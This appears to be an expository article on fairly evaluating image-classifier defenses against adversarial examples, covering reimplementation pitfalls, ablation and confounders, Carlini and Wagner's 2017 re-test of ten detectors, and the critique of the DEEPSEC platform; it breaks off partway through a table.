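# Fair evaluation of defenses against adversarial examples: rebuilding published defenses and isolating what each one adds

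## What a fair comparison of defenses requires

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a small allowed limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. A defense is any change to the classifier meant to prevent this. Researchers have proposed many defenses for image classifiers, and others have compared them to find out which ones work. The results depend on the defenses themselves, how faithfully the researchers rebuild each one, and which other techniques they combine with it.

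### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

In a standard illustration from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a photograph of a panda to GoogLeNet, a classifier for ImageNet photographs, which labeled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then changed every pixel value by 0.007, up or down, whichever would increase the network's error. GoogLeNet labeled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. A step of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, and people cannot see the difference.

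The definition includes a limit on the change because without one, an attacker could swap the panda for a real gibbon. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) lists the usual ways to measure the change: the number of altered pixels, the sum of the changes, the Euclidean distance between the two images, and the largest change to any one pixel, written $\ell_\infty$. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, a common limit is an $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about eight of the 256 brightness levels.

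A defense's accuracy figure means little without the limit on how much the attacker may change each pixel. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7. That figure cannot be right, because an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image plain gray.

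Clean accuracy and robust accuracy both matter for any defense. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and limit. Clean accuracy is measured directly, but robust accuracy is an upper estimate, because the attack may have missed adversarial examples that a better one would find.

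### Attackers, and defenses that only hide the gradient

A white-box attacker has the network's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to increase the network's error. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes a small step in the direction that increases the error, brings the image back within the allowed amount of change if the step exceeded it, and repeats, often a hundred times or more. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) classifies these attackers by whether they can send the network images and see its answers, have some of the training data, or both. An attacker with training data can train a substitute network, make adversarial examples against it, and send them to the target, which can work because examples made for one network often fool another.

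A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so white-box attacks should succeed at least as often. When they succeed less often, the usual cause is gradient masking, in which the defense makes the gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on this effect. One of the seven randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. The strongest attack in the defense's own paper left accuracy at 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 0.0% by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

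They also give warning signs: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, random guessing within the limit finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks missed, or accuracy stays above zero once the limit is removed. Black-box attacks that beat white-box attacks are another warning sign, which is why Mahmood and colleagues insist on testing with both. A network that resists every white-box attack also resists black-box ones, but surviving some white-box attacks may only mean that the network has hidden its gradients.

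An adaptive attack is one designed or trained to beat a particular defense. By 2020 nearly all defense papers tried one, but often did it poorly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the published defenses they studied. They used well-known tools, but no single attack would have worked on every defense, and they concluded that the job cannot be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) partly answers this with a program that searches for an attack suited to each defense. On ten of the 24 defenses tested, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks. On the other 14 it roughly matched or slightly beat AutoAttack. Both papers show that running one script against every defense does not test them all equally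 hard.

### Adversarial training and network retraining

Ordinary training looks for network weights that make the average error on the training images small. Adversarial training replaces each image by the worst version of it that the attacker could produce. Written as an average over the training images, the objective of Mądry and colleagues is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i).$$

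Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $n$ for the number of training images, and $x_i$ for one of those images, with its correct label $y_i$. The loss $L$ grows as the network's answer gets worse. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the perturbation limit allows, and $\delta_i$ is the change applied to $x_i$, which leaves $y_i$ as the correct label. The inner maximization finds the allowed change that increases the loss most for each image, so it is an attack on the current network. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to make the average loss on the changed images as low as possible. Without the inner maximization and the $\delta_i$, the formula describes ordinary training.

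Nobody can solve the inner problem of adversarial training exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of PGD per image, generating new examples as the weights changed. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a single gradient step and trained on an equal mix of clean and altered images. Their network's error on one-step adversarial examples of handwritten digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step examples at larger perturbation limits had no resistance to PGD. Describing a system as adversarially trained is therefore incomplete without naming the attack used to generate the training examples.

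The CIFAR-10 results show what adversarial training costs and what it buys. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Under attack the adversarially trained network scored as follows, at a limit of eight brightness levels:

| Attack | Network used to make the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
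| PGD, 7 steps | Copy trained on ordinary images | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Independent copy, adversarially trained | 64.2% |
| One gradient step | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |

Every row describes the same weights. If one paper reported the 86.0% and another the 45.8%, a reader could easily think they were two defenses of very different quality. Even the bottom row is a large gain over ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, which, judging by the tests of Athalye and colleagues, have essentially no accuracy left under a good white-box attack at this limit.

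Network retraining is a different thing with a similar name. Many defenses alter the images or the layers of the network, and the old weights no longer fit. Barrage of Random Transforms, for instance, puts each image through a random series of operations such as JPEG compression, swirling and added noise. A classifier that has only met normal photographs does badly on the results, so its builder trains it again on transformed ones. If $t$ is the transformation, the objective is

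$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta,\, t(x_i),\, y_i),$$

with no maximization in it. Nobody searches for a harmful change; the purpose is to get acceptable clean accuracy back. A defense that needs retraining is unusable without it, whereas most defenses run perfectly well without adversarial training. Mahmood and colleagues therefore allowed retraining where a defense required it and left adversarial training out.

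### Whose fault is a low score?

Anyone who has only a defense's paper has to reimplement the defense before comparing it with others. This was normal in 2018, when only four of the nine defenses that Athalye and colleagues studied had complete source code available. They wrote and released re-implementations, and this took five times as long as the security evaluation. The situation had improved by 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defenses they studied, either publicly or on request.

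A rebuilt defense may score badly because its mechanism is worthless, or because the rebuilder misread a formula, picked a poor setting, or left out a step that the original authors thought too obvious to print. The score alone is not enough to tell which. Even careful rebuilders make small substitutions. When Athalye and colleagues rebuilt PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up each image before classification, they used a newer version of that model because a trained copy was available.

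Mistakes can also make a defense look stronger than it is. Stochastic activation pruning switches off neurons at random, and computing its gradients involved dividing by numbers very close to zero. Athalye and colleagues' attack could not work properly until they dealt with this numerical problem. A less suspicious evaluator might have taken the failed attack as evidence of robustness.

The best safeguard is to reproduce the published result before trying to overturn it. In the same study, Athalye and colleagues rebuilt a set of image transformations whose strongest versions had kept over 60% accuracy under the original paper's attack. They reproduced those results on a different network, then applied a better attack that reduced accuracy to 0%. Since the rebuilt version had first behaved like the original, a faulty rebuild probably doesn't explain the drop. If a comparison skips this step,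 any low score it reports could come from a faulty rebuild rather than a weak defense.

### Who gets the credit for a high one?

A high score is also hard to interpret when a defense is combined with something else. The most likely source of confusion is adversarial training, because it can be added to almost any defense and greatly improves robustness by itself. Suppose an undefended network keeps 0% accuracy under attack, the same network with adversarial training keeps 46%, and adversarial training plus a new mechanism keeps 48%. A paper that compares 48% with 0% would report a gain of 48 points, though the mechanism added only two. Adversarial training is a confounder here, meaning a difference between the two systems, other than the mechanism, that could explain the result. Adding a mechanism can even make accuracy under attack lower than with adversarial training alone, and Tramèr and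 colleagues report combined defenses where this happened.

A mechanism can be tested fairly in two ways, and it could pass one test but fail the other. Comparing an ordinary network with and without the mechanism shows what it does alone. Comparing an adversarially trained network with and without it shows what it adds to adversarial training, which a serious user would probably already have in place.

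When a defense was proposed as a combination, stripping away the extras produces a score for something its authors never recommended. Athalye and colleagues handled this sensibly. Three of the nine defenses they evaluated came with a proposal to combine them with adversarial training. For those three, they list the mechanism alone in the summary table, note that they have done so, and refer the reader to the text for the combination.

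### What to hold equal

A fair comparison first requires testing the defenses on the same data. The nine defenses from ICLR 2018 were tested on three different datasets, so ranking them by final accuracy would be meaningless. Defense-GAN's 55% is for handwritten digits under a Euclidean limit, while the 47% for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues is for color photographs under a per-pixel limit.

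The defenses should also use the same network, at the same size. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks withstand attack better after adversarial training, and that small ones may learn nothing useful from it and give every image the same label. If a defense uses a bigger network, part of its score may come from the extra capacity.

Defenses can't always be compared on the same architecture. Ensemble defenses consist of several networks, and other defenses replace the output layer or the activation function, so forcing the standard network on them would test something else. Mahmood and colleagues used one architecture "whenever possible" and explained the exceptions. They then calculated the defense accuracy improvement, $A = D - V$, where $D$ is the accuracy of the defended network under a given attack procedure and $V$ is the accuracy of an undefended one. For a defense with its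 own architecture, the closest thing to a fair $V$ would come from that architecture with the protective part removed. The attack must also lower the undefended network's accuracy enough for a defense to show a gain. If it leaves that network at 99%, $A$ can't exceed one percentage point.

Each defense has to face an attacker with the same knowledge, perturbation limit and persistence. The attack should differ from defense to defense, for the reasons already given. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends scoring image by image and counting an image as correct only if the model labels it correctly under every attack tried. This avoids conflicting rankings, where defense A beats defense B under one attack and loses under another. Capping the attacker's computing time does not help, because a defense that only makes attacks ten times slower is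 no more robust.

Tuning effort is the hardest thing to equalize, and there is no standard unit for measuring it. Attack settings can change success rates by orders of magnitude, according to Carlini and colleagues, and defenses also have settings to tune. Researchers who know their own method well and rebuild a rival's from the published paper alone will probably tune the two unevenly without meaning to. If they publish the settings they tried for each system, readers can at least see the imbalance.

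### The 2019 guidance

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* was the closest the field had to an agreed standard. Its nine authors included people who built defenses and people who broke them, and they planned to keep revising the paper and its checklist. They warned against following the checklist mechanically, since a useless defense could satisfy every item.

Conference papers are too short to specify a defense completely, so Carlini and colleagues treat the source code as "the definitive reference for the algorithm". They want authors to release it along with the trained model used in the paper, because results on any other model may not match. They also ask for a one-line script that runs the whole defense on a given input. The checklist includes a missing release among the severe flaws, alongside the failure to try adaptive attacks. Following this guidance would remove most of the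 difficulty of rebuilding defenses, provided the released code is the code that produced the results. Five years later, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) still objected to authors making major changes to their research code after the fact.

Carlini and colleagues give less attention to ablation, the removal of one component while everything else stays the same. They list it under special cases and advise anyone who combines several techniques to argue why the combination is useful. Their detailed recommendation is to remove the protective components and attack what is left. If the remainder still looks robust, some part not meant for security is probably interfering with the attack. This is a good check on the attack, but it does not measure how many points each component contributed. To measure that, an evaluator has to run the combination with and without each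 part, under attacks fitted to each version.

If an earlier defense claimed 99% accuracy and a later attack cut it to 80%, then 80% is the figure to compare against.

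## Ten detection methods re-tested in 2017, most without released code

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, all from the first seven papers to propose such methods. A detector flags an altered image so that the system can refuse it, rather than trying to label it correctly. Carlini and Wagner contacted the authors but still had no code for seven of the ten methods, so they had to re-implement those seven.

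### One setup for ten detectors

Three of the methods train a neural network to tell natural images from adversarial ones. Three use principal component analysis (PCA), which rewrites data as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, ordered by how much of the variation each explains. Two apply other statistical tests. Of the remaining two, one blurs the image before classifying it, and the other adds randomness to the network and checks whether its output stays the same.

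Carlini and Wagner used two datasets in their tests, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST consists of 70,000 small grayscale images of handwritten digits, and their standard convolutional network labeled 99.4% of its test images correctly. For CIFAR-10, they used the network design and training procedure from one of the detector papers, by Metzen and colleagues, and reached 91.5% accuracy. Sharing a classifier keeps a detector from looking good merely because it was paired with a more robust network.

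They also used one strong attack throughout, which they had published earlier. The attacker picks a wrong label $t$ and looks for an altered image $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'}\; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, before conversion to a probability. The first term keeps the change small. The second term shrinks as the score for the wrong label rises relative to the highest of the other scores, and stops shrinking once it exceeds that score by $\kappa$. The constant $c$ balances the two terms, and the attack finds it by binary search. The attack uses raw scores because probabilities vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single value of $c$ would work well with them.

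This attack has no fixed perturbation limit, so instead of robust accuracy the study mostly reports the mean Euclidean distance between the original images and their adversarial versions. A useful detector should make that distance much larger. Without a detector, the distance was 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10.

Each detector could face three attackers:

- The zero-knowledge attacker does not know that there is a detector and attacks the plain classifier.
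- The limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its owner trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a copy on other data, attacks the copy, and hopes that the results transfer.
- The perfect-knowledge attacker has all the parameters and attacks classifier and detector together.

A detector that fails against the zero-knowledge attacker also fails against attackers who know more. The limited-knowledge test is therefore useful only for detectors that withstand the zero-knowledge attack but fail against the perfect-knowledge one.

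### The Grosse and Gong detectors

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, gave the classifier an extra class for adversarial examples. They trained an ordinary network, made adversarial examples against it from the training images, and then trained a new network on both. Each training batch was two thirds natural images with their usual labels and one third adversarial examples labeled as the extra class.

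They tested it on MNIST with two attacks. The fast gradient sign method is the single-step attack from the panda example. The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) changes only a few pixels, chosen for their effect on the label. The new network flagged at least 99.8% of the fast gradient sign examples and 83.8% of the JSMA ones. Accuracy on clean images fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

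Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network to label images as natural or adversarial. This detector was at least 99% accurate on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They then tried a "second-round" attack, altering the adversarial images again to fool the detector, but it still flagged essentially all of them.

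Both papers also reported results that showed weaknesses in their detectors. When Gong and colleagues trained their detector on CIFAR-10 examples with a change of 0.03 per pixel, it flagged 99.97% of new examples at that size but only 0.3% at 0.01. When Grosse and colleagues trained theirs only on fast gradient sign examples, it flagged 9.6% of JSMA examples. The detectors had apparently learned features specific to the attack or perturbation size used in training.

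Carlini and Wagner discuss both detectors under the confusing heading "adversarial retraining". In adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practiced it, the network learns the correct label of each altered image. Grosse's network instead learns to put altered images in a class of their own, and Gong's detector never learns the ordinary labels at all. Both detectors are built by training on adversarial examples, so an evaluator who relied on the name and excluded adversarial training as a confounder would remove the method the two papers propose.

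### Reproducing the claim, then attacking it

Carlini and Wagner re-implemented both detectors and first tested them against the fast gradient sign method and JSMA. The rebuilt versions caught nearly 100% of the examples. For JSMA, this is higher than the 83.8% that Grosse and colleagues had reported, probably because the original test was harder. They had made those examples against the defended network itself. When they made them against a separate network without the extra class, detection rose to 97%. Carlini and Wagner give one rounded figure for both detectors and both attacks, so a closer comparison isn't possible.

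Next they trained both detectors on MNIST with examples from their own, stronger attack. This favored the detectors, since the test used the same attack. Against a zero-knowledge attacker, Grosse's method flagged 98.5% of the new examples and labeled half of the rest correctly, while Gong's flagged 98%.

In the perfect-knowledge test of Grosse's method, Carlini and Wagner reused the same attack, because the extra class is just one more label. They ran it on the defended network with a wrong digit as the target, and it succeeded every time. The mean distance rose about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26.

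Gong's detector is a separate network, so they first had to merge it with the classifier into a single function $G$, which has one output for each of the $N$ ordinary classes and an extra one for "adversarial". The ordinary outputs are simply the classifier's raw scores, written $Z_F$. The extra output is

$$G_{\text{adv}}(x) = \big(1+Z_D(x)\big)\,\max_{1\le k\le N} Z_F(x)_k.$$

$Z_D$ is the detector's raw score, which is positive when the detector classifies the image as adversarial. If the largest ordinary score is also positive, the extra output is then larger than every ordinary score, and $G$ outputs "adversarial". When $Z_D$ is negative, $G$ outputs the classifier's usual label. An image that $G$ assigns to the wrong ordinary class has therefore fooled both networks. The attack on $G$ also succeeded every time, at a mean distance of 2.31.

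The limited-knowledge attacker did about as well. Carlini and Wagner split the training set in half, trained one network with Grosse's defense on each half, and used the first to attack the second. The attack succeeded 98% of the time at a mean distance of 5.3. The same attack between two undefended networks also succeeded 98% of the time, at a mean distance of 5.1.

### What the first check rules out

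Most mistakes in rebuilding a detector, such as swapping labels or scaling images differently in training and testing, would also have spoiled detection of the weak attacks. But the rebuilt detectors caught the weak attacks, and they caught the strong attack too when the attacker ignored the detector. They failed when the attacker took the detector into account, which suggests that the failure came from the detection method rather than from a mistake in rebuilding it. Athalye and colleagues relied on the same reasoning a year later.

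The check is limited because a careful and a careless version of the same detector could both score near 100% and still differ in how hard they are to evade. Some settings, such as the share of adversarial examples in each batch, may matter only under an adaptive attack. A better-tuned version of Grosse's method might have raised the distance somewhat above 2.26. I doubt tuning would have made the defense effective, since the attack beat it every time, but nobody measured this.

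Some other evidence suggests that the rebuilt Grosse detector was faithful. Carlini and Wagner thank Grosse, among other detector authors, for discussing the defense with them. In a footnote to their paper, Grosse and colleagues also concede that recent work had shown their approach to be vulnerable to optimization-based attacks, and add that these attacks take more computation.

The CIFAR-10 result for the two detectors is less well supported. To catch 70% of adversarial examples, the rebuilt versions wrongly flagged 40% of natural images. Carlini and Wagner say that neither defense claimed robustness on CIFAR, but Gong and colleagues did report at least 99% accuracy on it. Carlini and Wagner give no separate CIFAR-10 result for the rebuilt Gong detector against the weak attacks, so the stronger attack may explain the gap, or the rebuilt detector may never have worked properly on color photographs.

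### Rebuilt detectors that fell short

Metzen and colleagues' detector reads the inner layers of the classifier instead of the image. The rebuilt version caught 99% of the examples from simple attacks, so the check succeeded. Against the strong attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% while wrongly flagging 28% of natural images, even though the attack didn't try to evade the detector. They attribute the difference to the weak attacks in the original evaluation. But they also found the detector very hard to train, despite trying different optimizers, settings and starting weights, so someone with more practice might have trained a better one.

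The clearest mismatch between published and rebuilt results was for Li and Li's detector, which applies PCA to the inner layers and passes the image through a chain of simple classifiers, all of which must accept it as natural. Li and Li reported that the first classifier caught 80% of adversarial examples with no false alarms. The rebuilt version caught 62% on MNIST with a 37% false alarm rate, and 56% on CIFAR-10 with a 40% rate. Because false alarms add up along the chain, the full detector rejected 92% of natural images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

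Li and Li tested their defense on ImageNet photographs with an older attack. Carlini and Wagner changed both and do not report reproducing the original 80%. They argue that ImageNet classifiers are even easier to attack, which is a reason to doubt the defense but does not show that they rebuilt it correctly. An implementation error is therefore harder to rule out here than in the other nine results.

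A second method from Grosse and colleagues, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test, estimates whether two sets of images come from the same distribution. On MNIST, Grosse and colleagues needed 50 fast gradient sign examples or 100 JSMA examples to detect the difference reliably. Carlini and Wagner first confirmed that the test accepts two sets of natural images as alike. They then found that it failed to detect their own attack with 100 images on MNIST and with 10,000 on CIFAR-10. Their first check was weak, because a broken test that never raised an alarm would also have passed it.

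Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the test in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*. It failed on CIFAR-10 against six attacks, which makes it less likely that a coding mistake caused the 2017 failure. They then changed the test to compare images by their features from a late layer of a trained classifier, tune that comparison to separate the two sets, and allow for adversarial images that are not independent of one another. With sets of 500 images, the new version detected the attacks far better than the original.

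So both rebuilds were probably right about the test as published, but the broader idea still had some merit. Carlini and Wagner had allowed for this, writing that statistical tests would fail "without significant modification".

### Finding out why a defense seemed to work

Hendrycks and Gimpel observed that adversarial images put unusual weight on the later PCA components, which explain the least variation. Carlini and Wagner reproduced this result on MNIST and traced it to the pixels at the image border, which are almost always exactly zero in normal images. The attack makes some of them slightly positive. They found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10, which has no such blank border, so the original observation, though correct, was specific to MNIST.

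Bhagoji and colleagues proposed keeping only the first few principal components, so that an attacker has less to manipulate. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt this defense with the same small, fully connected network and trained 26 versions that kept between 9 and 784 components. The version with 25 was nearly three times as hard to attack as the one with all 784. But an ordinary convolutional network with no defense was more accurate and harder to attack than the 25-component version, so the defense looks good only when compared with its own baseline.

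That comparison changes both the PCA step and the type of network. To separate the two, they used a variant that reduces the image to a few principal components, reconstructs it, and passes it to a convolutional network. With the architecture held fixed, the PCA step added no robustness. This is effectively an ablation, and it is the study's best example of isolating what a mechanism contributes.

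The randomness-based detector by Feinman and colleagues looked partly successful until Carlini and Wagner changed their attack. The detector runs the network repeatedly with some neurons switched off at random, a technique called dropout, and flags images on which the answers vary. Carlini and Wagner first used a merged function like the one they had used against Gong's detector, and the defense still caught 60% of the examples. The measure of variation uses probabilities, so the attack could not find a good value of $c$. They then switched to a loss averaged over many copies of the network, each with random neurons switched off, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

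### Overall results and the advice on code

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their authors had believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was in use. Carlini and Wagner found that against the perfect-knowledge attacker, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. The table gives the mean distances they report for five of the ten detectors against the perfect-knowledge attacker.

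| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | 0.169 |
| Extra class (Grosse) | 2.26 | Less than 5% above baseline |
| Separate detector (Gong) | 2.31 | Less than 5% above baseline |
| Inner-layer detector (Metzen) | – | 0.227 |
| Density of last-layer features (Feinman) | 3.81 | – |
| Dropout randomness (Feinman) | 3.68 | 1.1 |

The density method has no CIFAR-10 figure because it did not work there even against the zero-knowledge attacker. At distances of 3.7 or 3.8, people begin to notice the changes to an MNIST digit. On CIFAR-10, the changes used to evade each detector stayed invisible to people. This was true even for dropout, the only detector Carlini and Wagner considered not completely broken.

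They advise researchers who propose new detectors to test them with strong attacks, including ones aimed at the detector, and on more than MNIST. They also ask for the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate, preferably 1%, because a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful or worthless depending on how many natural images it wrongly flags.

Carlini and Wagner advise releasing code, because withholding it "hinders future security analysis". They do not list the seven methods that lacked code. Gong and colleagues state in their paper that their code is available, and Grosse and colleagues invite readers to ask for theirs, yet the study describes both detectors as re-implementations. Carlini and Wagner released their own code under the open-source BSD license, on a page titled *Breaking Neural Network Detection Schemes*, so a detector's authors can check the evaluation for mistakes.

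## DEEPSEC: many defenses re-implemented on one platform, and the critique of it

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt detectors one at a time and fitted an attack to each. Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *DEEPSEC*, instead re-implemented many attacks and defenses in a single code base and ran them all through the same procedure. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Carlini (2019) argued in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* that DEEPSEC's main results were misleading, and presented the critique as a poster at the same conference.

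### How the platform worked

NESA's project page, *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, lists 16 attacks and 13 defenses. Eight of the attacks are designed to cause any wrong label, and the other eight a particular wrong label. Three of the defenses are detectors, and the other ten, which Ling and colleagues call complete defenses, are designed to label altered images correctly.

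An evaluation on MNIST or CIFAR-10 took four steps:

1. Train an undefended network and pick test images at random.
2. Run every attack on the undefended network and save the resulting adversarial examples.
3. Build a defended version of the network with each defense.
4. Give the saved examples to the defended networks and record how many each one labels correctly.

Ling and colleagues then averaged each complete defense's accuracy over all the attacks. The highest average on CIFAR-10 was for NAT, a simpler form of adversarial training than the PGD version of Mądry and colleagues. Ling and colleagues concluded that all the defenses were "more or less" effective, and that defenses which retrain the network usually do better than those which don't.

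Ling and colleagues seem to have done little to check their versions against the originals. Carlini says that CleverHans, a library of reference implementations, already had correct open-source versions of every attack and defense he examined, and that the group neither used them nor compared its own code with them. He agrees that reimplementing a method from scratch can be extremely valuable because it can expose mistakes in earlier results. To find those mistakes, though, someone has to compare the new version with the existing one.

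### Examples made for a different network

Carlini's first objection is that every adversarial example in step 2 was made for the undefended network, so the tests measured only whether those examples also fool the defended one. For the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under the same PGD attack differed by 36 points depending on which of the two networks the examples were made for.

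In *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), a discussion thread he opened on GitHub, Carlini compared this to building a computer that stores the bytes of each number in a strange order. Existing malware would fail on it, but only because the malware was written for a different machine.

Ling and colleagues replied in the thread that they had stated this condition at the start of their second section. Their attacker knows the network but not that a defense is in place, the same as the zero-knowledge attacker in the detector study. They added that an adaptive attack depends on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given adaptive attack is the best.

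Both points are fair, but an evaluator can do something between replaying old examples and inventing a new attack for each defense, which is to run the standard attack, unmodified, on the defended network. This takes no special skill. Ling and colleagues said that their code could do it for most defenses if the user swapped one model file for another, though Carlini had doubted that it could. Such a test would still overestimate the robustness of defenses that mask their gradients, but it would have given a much better estimate for the adversarially trained networks.

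DEEPSEC's conclusions also omitted the stated condition. Carlini accepted that the results are informative about whether adversarial examples transfer between networks, and suggested rewording the main findings accordingly. He reported that a speaker at another security conference, NDSS, had already cited the paper as evidence that existing defenses work against white-box attacks.

### Four attacks that did worse than they should

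Carlini also charges that DEEPSEC implemented attacks incorrectly. He examined four of the 16 attacks, and all four fooled the undefended network less often than he expected. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) several times. The FGSM, BIM and PGD figures are for a limit of 0.3.

| Attack | Success rate in DEEPSEC | Success rate elsewhere | Where the second figure comes from |
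|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's version, on DEEPSEC's own network |
| JSMA | 76% | 95% | The CleverHans version |
| BIM | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier published work |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier published work |

The FGSM result is the most convincing because the network was the same. In an unfinished draft of the critique, Carlini wrote that he copied DEEPSEC's trained weights into the software library that CleverHans used, and confirmed that the copy and the original gave the same label with the same confidence on every training and test image. The CleverHans attack fooled the copy 61% of the time, and the original network also mislabeled 61% of those altered images, so a mistake in porting the network can't explain the gap from DEEPSEC's published figure. The final critique gives 66% instead, without explaining the change, but either figure is about twice the published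 one.

For BIM and PGD, Carlini compared success rates on different networks, which could explain some of the gap. I doubt it explains much, since an undefended digit classifier rarely withstands an iterative attack with such a large perturbation limit.

Ling and colleagues also gave no error bars. When Carlini ran their FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The difference between two independent runs would then have a standard deviation of $6.8\sqrt{2}\approx 9.6$ points, so two single-run results would need to differ by about 19 points before chance became unlikely to explain the difference. Other attacks may vary less, but without repeated runs a reader can't tell which differences in the tables are real.

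The paper and the instructions with its code disagree on some settings. For a version of FGSM that starts with a random step, the draft notes that the paper gives a limit of 0.05 and a first step of 0.05, while the instructions give 0.1 and 0.5. Anyone trying to reproduce the published number would have to guess which pair produced it.

### The rebuilt adversarial training

Carlini examined only one of the 13 defenses, the PGD adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. He found that DEEPSEC's version differed from the original in three ways: the loss included clean images, the network was much smaller than the paper recommends, and training on MNIST lasted 20 passes through the data instead of 83.

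With clean images mixed in, the objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-w)\max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i) + w\,L(\theta,x_i,y_i)\Big],$$

where $w$ is the weight given to clean images and the other symbols are as before. The original method has $w=0$. In *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (2019), another GitHub thread, Ling and colleagues admitted that they had mixed the two "carelessly" and promised a fix. They argued that it should not weaken the defense, because a clean image is itself within the perturbation limit.

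The unmodified image is within the limit, since $\delta_i=0$ is allowed, but it is usually far from the worst case. The second term therefore rewards the network for doing well on easy images, and raising $w$ weakens the training against attacks. Aleksander Mądry, one of the method's inventors, wrote in the thread that his group had found that mixing produced less robust models overall.

Ling and colleagues chose the small network and short training deliberately. They wanted every defense to share the undefended network's architecture, number of training passes, batch size and optimizer, out of a reasonable concern that tuning each defense separately might be unfair. Carlini replied that Mądry and colleagues list the need for a larger network as one of their three contributions, so a version without it is a weakened defense presented under the original's name.

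Mądry took a position between them. He thought an evaluator could validly compare defenses using a fixed network and a fixed amount of training, provided the other settings, such as those of the PGD attack used in training, were retuned for those conditions. But he would not draw broad conclusions from conditions that might severely weaken one of the defenses.

I think Mądry is right. Using a training schedule chosen for an ordinary network for every defense favors those whose training resembles ordinary training. In their reply, Ling and colleagues proposed a better experiment, in which all the retrained defenses would use the same larger network. That would keep the comparison equal and give PGD training the capacity it needs.

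DEEPSEC's accuracy figures for PGD training can't be compared directly with the published ones, because the platform used transferred examples and wider limits. But DEEPSEC also ranked a simpler form of adversarial training above PGD training, while earlier tests that attacked the defended networks directly had found the reverse. Carlini says the three departures may explain the reversal, but he did not test them separately, and the transferred attacks could also have caused it.

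### Why a one-step attack looked stronger than an iterative one

Two of the attacks push an image toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The least-likely-class attack (LLC) takes one gradient step, and its iterative version (ILLC) takes many. ILLC is much stronger, yet in DEEPSEC's results LLC succeeded against the PGD-trained network 39% of the time and ILLC only 16.3%.

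Athalye and colleagues treat this kind of reversal as a sign of gradient masking. Here the cause was the choice of images. Ling and colleagues tested defenses only on examples that had already fooled the undefended network. On CIFAR-10, LLC had fooled it on 134 of 1,000 images and ILLC on all 1,000, so the two percentages have different denominators:

| Attack | Fooled the undefended network | Of those, also fooled the PGD-trained network | As a share of all 1,000 images |
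|---|---|---|---|
| LLC (one step) | 134 | 52 | 5.2% |
| ILLC (iterative) | 1,000 | 163 | 16.3% |

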